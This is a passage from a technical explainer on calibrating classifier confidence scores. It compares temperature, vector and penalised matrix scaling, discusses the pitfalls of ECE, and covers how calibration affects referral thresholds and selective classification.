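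The approximation needs many more examples than parameters. It predicts that unpenalised matrix scaling would raise the log loss on CIFAR-100 by about 1.0, but Berta and colleagues found an increase of between 8 and 38. For the average loss to be that large, matrix scaling must give almost no probability to the true class of many images.

### Pulling the classes towards a shared scale

The last column of the table comes from a method that lets each class depart from the common temperature only as far as the data justify. Berta and colleagues first apply ordinary temperature scaling to the log-probabilities. Call the result u_k for class k. They then compute

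p_k = exp((1 + v_k)·u_k + b_k) / Σ_j exp((1 + v_j)·u_j + b_j)

and choose the numbers v_k and b_k that minimise

log loss + (K/n) · Σ_k v_k² + (K/n) · Σ_k b_k²

The log loss measures how well the corrected probabilities fit the calibration set. The middle term penalizes the v_k, which are the differences between each class's scale and the shared one, and the last term penalizes the shifts b_k. If all the v_k and b_k are zero, the method is temperature scaling, so a class gets its own scale or shift only if the log loss falls by more than the penalty rises. The factor K/n strengthens the penalty when there are many classes and weakens it when there are many examples.

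The initial temperature scaling makes the penalty comparable between networks. Changing a scale from 1 to 1.1 affects the probabilities much more when the logits are large, so without this step the same penalty would restrict a network with small logits more than one with large logits.

A rough calculation shows how strict the penalty is. Suppose that the data alone would favour a shift b for one class, and hold the other parameters fixed. Near its minimum, the log loss summed over all examples rises by about (h/2)·(b_k − b)², where the curvature h is at most about the number of examples of that class. On the same scale, the penalty is K·b_k². The minimum of the sum is at

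b_k = b · h / (h + 2K)

With 500 examples per class and ten classes, the fit can keep up to 96% of the shift. With 50 examples per class and 100 classes, it keeps at most 20%, and with ImageNet's 25 examples per class, about 1%. The shifts almost vanish on ImageNet, which helps explain why the penalised method improved on temperature scaling there by only 0.002. This shrinkage may also explain why the method did worse than plain vector scaling for LeNet on CIFAR-100, since LeNet needed large corrections for individual classes and the penalty suppressed part of them.

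The matrix version adds a third term, K(K − 1)/n times the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. The penalty for changing one of these entries is therefore K − 1 times the penalty for an equal change to a class's own scale. Kull and colleagues instead average their penalty over the entries, so the penalty on each one shrinks as the number of classes grows.

Berta and colleagues searched for better penalty strengths and exponents on 33 tabular datasets. The search favoured penalties that grow with the number of parameters. However, the tuned settings did no better than the simple ones given here on 32 other datasets, so Berta and colleagues kept the simple settings as defaults.

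They then compared the methods in their 1,365 tabular experiments, which cover seven kinds of model and 65 datasets, with three splits of each dataset. The numbers are average changes on test data.

| Method | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0148 | −0.0024 |
| Vector scaling | −0.0053 | −0.0032 |
| Vector scaling with a penalty | −0.0174 | −0.0034 |
| Matrix scaling | +0.0642 | +0.0018 |
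| Matrix scaling with penalties | −0.0210 | −0.0046 |

Plain vector scaling improved the Brier score more than temperature scaling did, but it improved the log loss less. A few very confident mistakes could produce this pattern, because they raise the log loss far more than the Brier score.

Berta and colleagues also ranked the methods on each dataset by log loss. Only penalised matrix scaling was significantly better than every other method. Penalised vector scaling's average improvement was three times that of plain vector scaling, but the two did not differ significantly in the rankings, so the penalty seems to help mainly by preventing occasional large failures.

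Dirichlet calibration did poorly in this study, raising the log loss of every CIFAR-100 network, although Kull and colleagues had used it to lower the loss of the same kinds of network. The main difference is that Kull and colleagues tuned its penalties for each network, while Berta and colleagues used one recommended value for every network because tuning would have taken too long. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against the default setting than against Dirichlet calibration itself.

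### A larger test

For *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues collected stored predictions from 1,791 combinations of model and dataset, 632 of which have more than two classes. They fitted each method with its default settings to one set of predictions, scored it on another, and ranked the methods by how much they improved the Brier score, which also worsens when a method reduces the ability to tell classes apart. A method's win rate in an experiment is the share of competing methods it beats.

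Penalised matrix scaling had the highest average win rate across three multiclass benchmarks, followed by penalised vector scaling and plain vector scaling. Splines, which fit a smooth curve to each class separately, came fourth, per-class sigmoids came fifth, and temperature scaling ranked lower. The next table gives the average improvement in Brier score, multiplied by 100, and includes ImageNet, which the ranking leaves out.

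| Benchmark (experiments) | Temperature | Per-class sigmoids | Vector | Vector, penalised | Matrix, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tabular models (520) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Newer tabular models (84) | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Image networks (20) | 4.09 | 4.52 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.17 |
| ImageNet networks (8) | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.33 | not run |

The newer tabular models were so well calibrated that no method had much to correct. On the 20 image networks, every method in the table with class parameters beat temperature scaling. The order changes when the same experiments are scored by the ECE of the top answer, the measure Guo and colleagues used. Temperature scaling lowers this error by 8.58 percentage points, vector scaling by 8.52 and per-class sigmoids by 8.21. The 2017 finding therefore still holds for that measure. Class parameters mainly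 improve the probabilities of the other classes, though vector scaling also raised these networks' accuracy by 0.62 points on average.

Per-class sigmoids fall behind other methods as the number of classes grows. They did as well as vector scaling on the older tabular models but worse on the image networks. On ImageNet, they gave a third as much improvement as temperature scaling and lowered accuracy by 0.23 points. Splines show the same tendency. They beat penalised matrix scaling more often than not on tabular datasets with three classes, but matrix scaling did relatively better when the comparison also included datasets with four to six classes.

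Per-class parameters can do worse than a single temperature when each class has few positive examples. With 25,000 calibration images and a thousand classes, each sigmoid is fitted to 25 positive and 24,975 negative cases. If the network is overconfident everywhere, a single temperature can be fitted to correct this using all 25,000 images, but each sigmoid has only its own 25 positives from which to estimate the same correction.

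The final division by the sum adds to the problem, because small errors accumulate. Suppose the correct class has a score of 0.9 and the scores of the other 999 classes should total 0.1. If each of those 999 scores is too high by just 0.0002, the total becomes 1.2 and the division lowers 0.9 to 0.75. Fitting the sigmoids cannot account for this, because it minimises each sigmoid's loss separately, before the division.

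A shared softmax does not solve the shortage of examples, since plain vector scaling did even worse than the sigmoids on ImageNet. The methods that succeeded there rely on parameters shared by all classes. Penalised vector scaling stays close to a single temperature, and the best method there, ensemble temperature scaling, has no per-class parameters. It uses three free parameters to mix the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes. It improved the Brier score by 0.42 on the table's scale.

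With so many classes, it also matters whether the inputs are log-probabilities or raw logits. Berta and colleagues used log-probabilities for these comparisons. When they fitted vector scaling to raw logits instead, it never improved on the original ImageNet scores, apparently because unequal scales multiply the constant shared by all the logits by different amounts, so softmax no longer cancels it.

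### One question in place of a thousand

For users who need only the confidence of the top answer, *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) proposes asking whether each prediction is correct instead of asking separately whether each class is the right one. The method, called Top-versus-All, has three steps.

1. For each calibration example, record the network's confidence s and set y to 1 if its answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong.
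2. Fit an ordinary two-class correction to these pairs.
3. Apply it to the confidence of each new prediction and leave the predicted class as it is.

If the network is right 80% of the time, 25,000 ImageNet examples give a single shared correction 20,000 positive cases (correct predictions) and 5,000 negative cases (errors). Fitting a separate correction for each of the thousand classes leaves 25 positive cases per class.

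The same idea changes how one fits a temperature. If s is the network's confidence in its predicted class, the new loss is −log s when the prediction is right, the same as the usual log loss, and −log(1 − s) when it is wrong. The new loss therefore penalises confidence in a wrong answer directly, whereas the usual loss lowers it only by raising the probability of the true class.

The following ECE values are averages for two families of ImageNet networks. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the observed accuracy of its bin.

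| Method | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.26% | 4.40% |
| Temperature scaling, usual loss | 2.65% | 4.09% |
| Temperature scaling, single question | 1.89% | 2.96% |
| Histogram binning, one correction per class | 7.49% | 6.59% |
| Histogram binning, single question | 0.55% | 0.52% |

Pooling the classes helps binning far more than it helps temperature scaling, which already learns from all the examples. On three text datasets with only three classes each, temperature scaling gained nothing. The very low ECE values for binning deserve some caution, because ECE itself uses bins, and Berta and colleagues warn that it favours binning methods.

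Vector scaling can also use the new loss. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* adds a penalty of 0.01 times the average of (v_k − 1)², where v_k is the scale of class k. This reduced the ECE of the ResNets from 2.77% with ordinary vector scaling to 1.67%. For one ResNet, the penalised version outperformed temperature scaling with the new loss only once the calibration set reached about 15,000 images, or 15 per class.

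The single question calibrates only the average over all predicted classes, and according to the paper, it is unlikely to improve per-class calibration.

### Rare classes

Averages of 25 or 500 examples per class are representative only if the dataset is balanced. In an unbalanced one, the common classes may have thousands of examples and the rare ones a handful, so a shared temperature reflects mostly the common classes. Fitting a separate sigmoid to a rare class avoids this, but there may be too few positive examples to fit it reliably. With ten, the frequency of the class is uncertain by about a third in either direction.

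Penalised vector scaling automatically restrains the shifts of rare classes to some extent. Take ten classes and 5,000 calibration examples. By the formula for the retained share of a shift, a class with 2,000 examples can keep up to 99% of the shift estimated from its data, while a class with ten examples keeps at most a third. The penalty is the same for both classes, but the rare class has less data to offset it. Berta and colleagues expect penalties to matter even more for unbalanced datasets than for balanced ones. This is reasonable, but their results do not single out rare classes and so do not test it directly.

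### Many labels, or many motors

Birdsong recordings combine rare classes with several labels per input. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (Schwinger, McEwen et al., 2025) tested four classifiers on soundscape recordings from seven datasets, each with 21 to 132 species. Two classifiers were consistently underconfident and the other two mostly overconfident, and calibration varied considerably between datasets and between species.

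With one sigmoid per species, a temperature only moves scores towards or away from 0.5, so softening overconfident detections also raises low scores, which can make them less accurate. Suppose a classifier gives each of 132 species a score of 0.02, which implies an average of 2.6 species in the clip. A temperature of 2 would raise each score to 0.125 and the implied average to 16.5 species. A learned shift for each species can offset this increase.

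Schwinger and colleagues found that Platt scaling improved calibration significantly with only ten minutes of labelled recordings from the site where the model is used. Parameters shared by all datasets worked less well because the datasets differ too much.

Ten minutes of audio can be enough to fit one scale and one shift for a recording site, but rarely a pair for each species. The sparsest of the seven datasets has 50,760 annotated calls from 81 species in 285 hours, so an average ten minutes contains about 30 calls, or one for every three species. The densest has 5,493 calls from 51 species in 0.8 hours, or about 22 calls per species in ten minutes.

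The study also reports that calibration seemed better for less frequent species. This may partly be because the ECE can be low for a rare species even if the classifier never detects it. For a species present in 0.1% of clips, a classifier that always outputs zero has an ECE of only 0.001.

Robot control is a case with separate outputs and plenty of examples. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Some choose one token for each dimension of the movement, such as wrist rotation or gripper opening, using a separate softmax for each choice. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied four such models in simulation. As a baseline, they averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and treated the result as the chance that the robot would complete its task.

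They found that some dimensions were systematically overconfident and others underconfident. Training data may be one reason: nearly every demonstration includes opening or closing the gripper, but fewer include rotating the wrist. They therefore give each dimension d its own scale and shift:

confidence = (1/D) · Σ_d sigmoid(α_d·p_d + β_d)

Here D is the number of dimensions and p_d is the probability of the token chosen for dimension d. An arm with seven dimensions needs 14 parameters, a scale and a shift for each dimension. Every trial provides a probability for every dimension and one outcome, success or failure, so 200 trials give 200 examples for each pair of parameters. In image classification, 200 images split among a hundred classes would give each class an average of two examples.

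Fitting each pair separately can still leave the formula's average miscalibrated. Suppose that three quarters of all trials succeed and that the gripper's probability reveals nothing about which ones. Its calibrated value is then always 0.75. If the wrist's calibrated value is 0.6 in half of the trials and 0.9 in the other half, the averages are 0.675 and 0.825, which are both too close to 0.75. Fitting all the pairs together to the final average can avoid this. The formula also uses probabilities instead of log-odds, so it loses detail at high confidence.

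### Choosing a correction

When users of a softmax network look only at its top answer, the evidence supports using a single temperature, or the Top-versus-All approach if there are hundreds of classes or more. Per-class parameters do little to improve the accuracy of the top answer's confidence, and they can make it worse when there are few examples per class.

Per-class parameters are justified when users act on probabilities other than the top one, or when they need the score for a particular class to be right. Plain vector scaling is safe with several hundred calibration examples per class. At around 50 per class, the benefit depends on the network: it helped LeNet a great deal but did not help ResNet-110. With around 50 examples per class or fewer, penalised vector scaling is the better default because it falls back to a single temperature when there is too little data. Penalised matrix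 scaling did better still in most comparisons with up to about 200 classes, especially where a network confuses particular pairs of classes. At a thousand classes, its million parameters make it impractical.

Separate sigmoids suit tasks in which several labels can be right at once. They also suit tasks with only a few classes, where they perform about as well as vector scaling and are quick to fit. Each label needs enough positive examples. For labels with only a few positive examples, a scale and shift shared by all labels from the same source is safer.

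## How can one tell whether calibration has worked?

Calibration has worked if the corrected scores on new examples are closer to the true frequencies than the original scores were. Researchers can't observe those frequencies directly, so they usually estimate the gap with the expected calibration error (ECE). However, a low ECE is weaker evidence of success than it seems, and a high ECE can be due to sampling error.

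### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a two-class network gives 1,000 answers. It attaches a confidence of 0.52 to 450 of them, all wrong, and 0.58 to the other 550, all right. With ten bins of equal width, every answer falls in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. The average confidence there is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) constructed this example in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. Twenty bins would separate the two groups and give

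ECE = 0.45 × |0 − 0.52| + 0.55 × |1 − 0.58| = 0.465

The network and its answers are the same in both calculations.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, averaging scores within bins never makes the measured calibration error larger than the true error, and makes it smaller whenever a bin contains errors in opposite directions. For any choice of bins, they could construct data on which the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1.

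Calibration errors at different scores can cancel when the scores fall in the same bin. This is a particular problem for Platt scaling, temperature scaling and vector scaling, because their outputs vary continuously and every bin mixes different scores. Histogram binning avoids the problem because it outputs only a few distinct values, so each can have its own bin.

Kumar and colleagues tested how much calibration error is missed with the usual bins. They applied Platt scaling to the top-answer confidence of an ImageNet network and measured the error on 25,000 images as the root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins but was at least twice that with finer bins. The ECE also rose with the number of bins.

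"Verified Uncertainty Calibration" introduces the scaling-binning calibrator, a compromise between scaling and histogram binning. It fits a sigmoid, sorts the sigmoid's outputs into bins and replaces each output with the average output in its bin. Histogram binning averages the labels instead, which vary much more because they are all 0 or 1. With 1,000 calibration examples from CIFAR-10 and 100 bins per class, the scaling-binning calibrator had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning.

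### Errors that chance creates

Finer bins hold fewer answers each, and this pushes the ECE up. Take a perfectly calibrated network that gives 200 answers with confidences close to 0.8, sorted into ten bins of 20. The share of right answers in a bin has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.089

The average distance from the true value is about four fifths of the standard deviation, or 0.07. Because the ECE takes absolute values, bins that come out too high do not offset bins that come out too low, so the network will have an ECE of about 0.07 even though its true calibration error is zero. With 20,000 answers, its ECE would be about 0.007.

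Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences were distributed like those of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. In a million simulated test sets of 200 examples, the ECE with 15 bins was systematically too high. For miscalibrated classifiers, the ECE could be too high or too low, depending on whether chance or cancellation had the larger effect. The best number of bins grew with the size of the test set. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper limits on the bias, as well as the number of bins that minimises it.

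The bias can lead developers to choose the wrong correction. Roelofs and colleagues compared histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling on ten image networks. The best method by ordinary ECE was also the best by their most careful estimate for only three networks, which is no better than guessing. The two matched for seven networks when they used a version of ECE that puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and adds bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next. The careful estimate came from curves fitted to the data, so it was not exact either.

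Meteorologists found a simple way to remove most of the bias from squared gaps. In each bin with n_m answers, they subtract the part of the squared gap that chance would produce:

(accuracy − average confidence)² − accuracy · (1 − accuracy) / (n_m − 1)

If a bin of 20 answers has an average confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9, the squared gap is 0.010 and the correction is 0.005, so chance could explain about half of the apparent error. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with this correction, the number of test examples needed for a given precision grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of the number itself.

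### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Nixon and colleagues compared the ordinary ECE, which pools the top answers of all classes, with a version that calculates the error for each predicted class separately. They applied both measures to histogram binning, fitted either to all classes together or to each class separately.

| Correction | CIFAR-10, ECE | CIFAR-10, by class | ImageNet, ECE | ImageNet, by class |
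|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.067 | 0.224 |
| Binning, classes pooled | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.181 |
| Binning, each class separately | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.083 | 0.156 |

Each correction scores better on the measure that resembles it. Fitting each ImageNet class separately gave a worse ordinary ECE than no correction, but the best result on the other measure. Chance probably accounts for a good part of the large ImageNet values in the last column, because the validation set has only 50 images per class.

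Nixon and colleagues ranked eight corrections of one CIFAR-10 network by 32 different measures. Temperature scaling came first by the ordinary ECE, but seventh when they calculated the error for each predicted class with equal numbers of answers per bin. Class-by-class histogram binning went from first to last when they replaced absolute gaps with squared ones and changed nothing else. Some of these corrections may have performed so similarly that small differences were enough to reorder them. Even so, a claim that one method has the lowest ECE means little without the details of the calculation.

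Bins holding equal numbers of predictions made the rankings more stable. When the number of bins varied between 10 and 50, the average correlation between rankings was 0.59 with these bins and 0.37 with bins of equal width.

### Class-wise ECE and its many tiny scores

For a correction with parameters for each class, the obvious measure is the per-class ECE, also known as class-wise ECE. Written as a formula, it is

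class-wise ECE = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_m (n_mk / n) · |frequency of class k in bin m − average score of class k in bin m|

Here n_mk is the number of examples whose score for class k falls in bin m.

With many classes, the class-wise ECE can look excellent even when a network is poorly calibrated, because most of the scores are close to zero, and so are their errors. Suppose a network with 1,000 equally common classes always has a confidence of 0.9, spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other classes, and is right 60% of the time. Its ordinary ECE is 0.30. The network predicts any given class for one image in a thousand, with a gap of 0.3 between confidence and accuracy, which adds 0.0003 to the error for that class. For the other 999 images, the class has a score of 0.0001 and a true frequency of 0.0004, which adds another 0.0003. The class-wise ECE is therefore 0.0006.

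Multiplying by the number of classes makes the value easier to read but doesn't change how much tiny scores count relative to large ones. Nixon and colleagues suggest counting only scores above a threshold such as 0.01. The threshold should depend on the use, because for a rare disease the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 may be what matters.

### Calibration error and refinement error

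Log loss and the Brier score need no bins, but they mix calibration with the ability to tell classes apart. The two parts can be written separately. Let p be the vector of scores for an input, and let c be the true class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same vector. Then

expected loss = average of d(p, c) + average of e(c)

The first term is the calibration error and the second is the refinement error.

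| Loss | d(p, c) | e(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Σ_k (p_k − c_k)² | Σ_k c_k(1 − c_k) |
| Log loss | Σ_k c_k log(c_k / p_k) | −Σ_k c_k log c_k |

The calibration error is zero only if the scores equal the class frequencies among the examples that receive those scores. For the refinement error to be zero, all examples with the same score vector must belong to one class.

Silva Filho and colleagues work through a case with ten examples. For four of them, a classifier outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0), but the true frequencies are (0.75, 0.25, 0). For the other six, it outputs (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), but the true frequencies are (0.17, 0.50, 0.33). The next table adds two corrections. One outputs the overall class frequencies, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), for every example, and the other outputs the true frequencies of each group.

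| Scores | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.195 | 0.517 | 0.712 |
| Same frequencies for every example | 0 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| True frequencies of each group | 0 | 0.517 | 0.517 |

Both corrections are perfectly calibrated, so every version of the ECE would give them the same score, even though the constant forecast does not distinguish between examples. Its Brier score reflects this loss, because removing the calibration error lowered the score by 0.195 but merging the two groups raised it by 0.123.

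A post-hoc correction can give the same scores to inputs that previously had different ones, but it cannot separate inputs that already have identical scores, so it can raise the refinement error but not lower it. If the expected log loss or Brier score falls after the correction, the calibration error must have fallen by at least as much. Accuracy can still improve if the correction changes the predicted class.

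In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues turned this argument into a measure called post-hoc improvement:

post-hoc improvement = loss on the test set before the correction − loss on the same test set after it

Some researchers prefer the Brier score to the log loss for judging whether calibration has worked, because a single probability of zero for the true class makes the log loss infinite. In Berta and colleagues' earlier tabular experiments, for example, isotonic regression improved the Brier score about as much as temperature scaling did but made the log loss much worse, because it sometimes assigns a probability of zero.

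Binning methods rank well in *CalArena* by improvement in ECE, but they worsen the Brier score. On the older tabular models with several classes, they did worse than no correction. Binning may give scores of 0.71 and 0.79 the same new value, which discards a real difference between the cases. ECE does not measure this loss. A variant of isotonic regression that joins its steps with sloping lines did better than the standard version, which supports this explanation. Kumar and colleagues accept some loss of this kind in exchange for a calibration error they can measure, and prove that the loss is small when there are many bins.

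Post-hoc improvement does not show how much calibration error is left. *Rethinking Early Stopping* proves that a classifier's calibration error equals the largest fall in loss that any correction could achieve. A developer can therefore look for remaining error by fitting a second, more flexible correction on top of the first. If the loss on new data falls again, the first correction left some error. If it doesn't, there may still be error that the second correction cannot remove.

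### When the labels themselves are in dispute

All these measures compare scores with labels, but people often disagree about the right label, and the disagreement is usually settled by majority vote. If seven of ten dermatologists call a lesion a melanoma, the label is simply "melanoma" and omits the disagreement, so a network that outputs 0.7 for such lesions appears underconfident.

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) first tested temperature scaling on artificial data in three clusters. Annotators always agreed on two of the clusters but split 70 to 30 on the middle one. Fitting the temperature to majority votes lowered the ECE measured against those votes from 3.25% to 1.11%. However, the ECE measured against a randomly chosen annotator's label rose from 6.26% to 9.64%, because the scaling had made the network more confident about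 cases on which annotators disagreed.

Tao and colleagues then tested real networks on four datasets. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and ChaosNLI has 100 judgements for each pair of sentences on whether one follows from the other. The two sets of skin images, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, had no such annotations, so they simulated the annotators. The table gives the ECE against a random annotator's label. "Vector" is vector scaling, which they call Platt scaling.

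| Dataset and network | No correction | Temperature, votes | Vector, votes | Temperature, all labels | Vector, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97% | 4.29% | 4.29% | 1.51% | 1.52% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa | 27.79% | 10.55% | 11.16% | 3.22% | 2.66% |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet | 25.87% | 18.72% | 19.16% | 9.76% | 9.98% |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 34.56% | 22.25% | 23.10% | 5.13% | 4.05% |

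The labels mattered far more than the number of parameters. But once the labels reflected the disagreement, using separate parameters for each class did improve class-wise ECE. On ChaosNLI, class-wise ECE was 4.62% with temperature scaling and 2.43% with vector scaling, and vector scaling was also better for the other seven combinations of network and dataset. The skin datasets are weaker evidence for this, because their simulated disagreement depended only on the class of the image, which makes it easy to learn with parameters for each class.

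Tao and colleagues fitted a temperature to one label per example, drawn at random from the dozens its annotators had given, and in every case the ECE was within 0.6 percentage points of the ECE obtained with all the labels. Over many examples, randomly drawn labels occur with the same frequencies as the full set of judgements, whereas majority votes do not. A project that can collect only one label per calibration example can therefore assign each example to a random annotator.

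The scores should match the frequencies of a random annotator's labels if users want to know how likely an expert is to agree with the network, and the frequencies of the annotators' vote if users want to predict a panel's decision. Neither gives the probability that a lesion is malignant, because only a biopsy or the later course of the disease can show whether it is.

### Checking a per-class calibrator

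A reasonable check has five steps.

1. Decide what a score should mean, and choose test labels to match.
2. Calculate the log loss and Brier score before and after the correction. To see whether chance could explain the difference, draw 1,000 new test sets from the original one with replacement and recalculate it each time. If the middle 95% of the results include zero, the test has not shown an improvement.
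3. Repeat this for each class that affects a decision, treating it as a yes-or-no question. If the system divides separate sigmoid scores by their sum, test the scores after the division, since those are what users receive.
4. Draw a reliability diagram for each of these classes, with equal numbers of examples per bin. Leave out scores too small to affect any decision, and add a confidence interval to every point.
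5. If an ECE is needed, state the number and type of bins. Then simulate labels as if every score were correct, and report the average ECE of these simulations as the value that chance alone would produce.

Silva Filho and colleagues describe the Clopper–Pearson method for the intervals in the fourth step. It treats the examples in a bin as repeated draws with one fixed probability. Suppose a rare class has 12 test examples with scores around 0.75, six of which belong to the class. The observed frequency is 0.50, but the 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 0.79, so the scores could be correct. With 60 out of 120, the interval would be 0.41 to 0.59, and the network would clearly be overconfident about that class. If the diagrams contain 100 points, about five intervals will miss the diagonal even for a perfectly calibrated network, so a single miss is a reason to collect more examples of that class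 before changing its scale or shift.

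## Do calibrated scores help a system flag its own mistakes?

A system that hands doubtful cases to experts can select those with confidence scores below a threshold that has a fixed meaning, such as a 90% chance of being right. It can also rank its answers by score and hand over as many of the most doubtful as the experts have time for. The threshold requires calibrated scores, while ranking only requires right answers to score higher than wrong ones. A correction can therefore repair the calibration but leave the ranking unchanged or make it worse.

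### The price of a wrong threshold

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and that referring a case to a human costs 0.1. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average. Referral is cheaper when

1 − p > 0.1, which means p < 0.9

For any referral cost c between 0 and 1, the system should refer the case when p is below 1 − c. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who published a design for an optimal character-reading system in 1957. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, point out that nobody can apply the rule directly because the true probability is unknown. The system has to use its confidence score instead.

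An overconfident score makes the system answer when it should refer. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of 0.1, and answers with a score of 0.95 are right only 80% of the time. The scores imply an expected loss of 0.05 per answer, so the system answers every such case, but the actual average loss is 0.20. Over 1,000 of these cases, it makes 200 errors instead of the expected 50, for a total loss of 200. Referring them all would have reduced the loss to 100.

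Underconfidence wastes experts' time because the system refers cases that it could have answered itself. Suppose that each referral carries a loss of 0.10 and each wrong answer a loss of 1. If answers with a score of 0.85 are right 97% of the time, the system refers these cases at a loss of 0.10 each, although answering them would carry an expected loss of only 0.03. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, argue that research on calibration has neglected this burden on experts.

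If a system flags answers that score below a fixed threshold of 0.9, miscalibration matters only when it moves a score across that threshold. A score of 0.99 that should be 0.93 leads to the same decision. A developer could even skip calibration and use held-out data to find the raw score at which accuracy reaches 90%. Calibrated scores are more useful when some mistakes are worse than others. If wrongly calling a skin lesion harmless is 10 times as bad as other mistakes, the threshold for that answer rises to 1 − 0.1/10 = 0.99, and the score has to be correct for that answer in particular.

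### How well do the scores order the answers?

Selective classification means answering only when a score passes a threshold and abstaining otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers. As the threshold falls, coverage rises, and accuracy on the answered cases usually drops towards the network's overall accuracy. Plotting accuracy against coverage gives the accuracy–coverage curve. Some papers plot the error rate, or risk, instead of accuracy and summarise the curve by the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). A low AURC can result from scores that rank correct answers above wrong ones, or from a network that makes few errors.

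A measure called AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 50% and a perfect order gives 100%.

Even a high AUROC leaves many errors undetected. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, a 110-layer ResNet had an accuracy of 94.3% on the CIFAR-10 photographs and an AUROC of 90%. A threshold that accepted 95% of its right answers also accepted 43% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 photographs, the system would answer about 921, getting 25 wrong, and refer the other 79, of which it would have gotten 32 wrong. Accuracy on the answered photographs would rise to 97.3%.

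An organisation whose experts can review a fifth of all cases can set its threshold without calibration, by picking the score that a fifth of the held-out cases fall below. With 1,000 held-out cases, chance alone would move the share of later cases sent to the experts by about 1.3 percentage points.

### Corrections that keep the order and corrections that change it

Applying a strictly increasing function to the confidence scores doesn't change how the answers are ranked. If it turns scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 into 0.92, 0.80 and 0.65, the first answer still ranks highest and the third lowest. At any given coverage the system accepts the same answers as before, so the accuracy–coverage curve and the AUROC stay the same. But a threshold of 0.9 now selects a different point on the curve, because it accepts one of these answers instead of two. This kind of calibration can therefore move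 the system to the right point on its curve, but raising the curve requires a better ranking.

Histogram binning is not strictly increasing, because it gives every answer in a bin the same score. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, advise against it for this reason. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* similarly recommends temperature scaling or isotonic regression for users who need to rank predictions, even though binning had the lowest ECE in its tests. Isotonic regression also creates ties, but only between neighbouring scores where accuracy did not rise with confidence on the calibration set, so it loses little useful ranking information.

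Temperature scaling cannot reorder answers when there are two classes, because the confidence then depends only on the difference between two logits. With three or more classes it can. If z_1 is the largest logit, the confidence is

1 / (1 + Σ_{j≥2} exp(−(z_1 − z_j)/T))

Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs.

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
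| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At a very low temperature, the runner-up dominates the sum, so the order depends on the top class's lead over the runner-up. That lead is 1 for the first input and 0.1 for the second, so the first ranks higher. At a very high temperature, the order depends on the top class's lead over the average logit. That lead is 0.67 for the first input and 1.03 for the second, so the second ranks higher. Changing the temperature therefore changes how much the classes below the runner-up count, and whether this helps to find errors depends on the network.

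Two answers swap places whenever their scores are equal at some temperature between 1 and the fitted T, which need not be unusual if T is far from 1. Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be very rare because two scores are equal only at isolated temperatures, but one such temperature in that range is enough to cause a swap.

### When separate parameters repair the order

A separate scale and shift for each class can reorder answers much more. Suppose a network is overconfident when it answers "cat" and underconfident when it answers "dog". It gives 400 such answers, 100 at each of four confidence levels.

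| Answer | Confidence | Right out of 100 | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.95 | 85 | 0.85 |
| dog | 0.90 | 98 | 0.98 |
| dog | 0.75 | 90 | 0.90 |
| cat | 0.70 | 50 | 0.50 |

The correction acts on the log-odds of the confidence. It uses a scale of 0.83 and a shift of −0.70 for "cat" and a scale of 1.54 and a shift of 0.50 for "dog". The most confident "cat" answers drop from first place to third.

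| Share of cases answered | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, corrected order |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85% | 98% |
| 50% | 91.5% | 94% |
| 75% | 91% | 91% |
| 100% | 80.75% | 80.75% |

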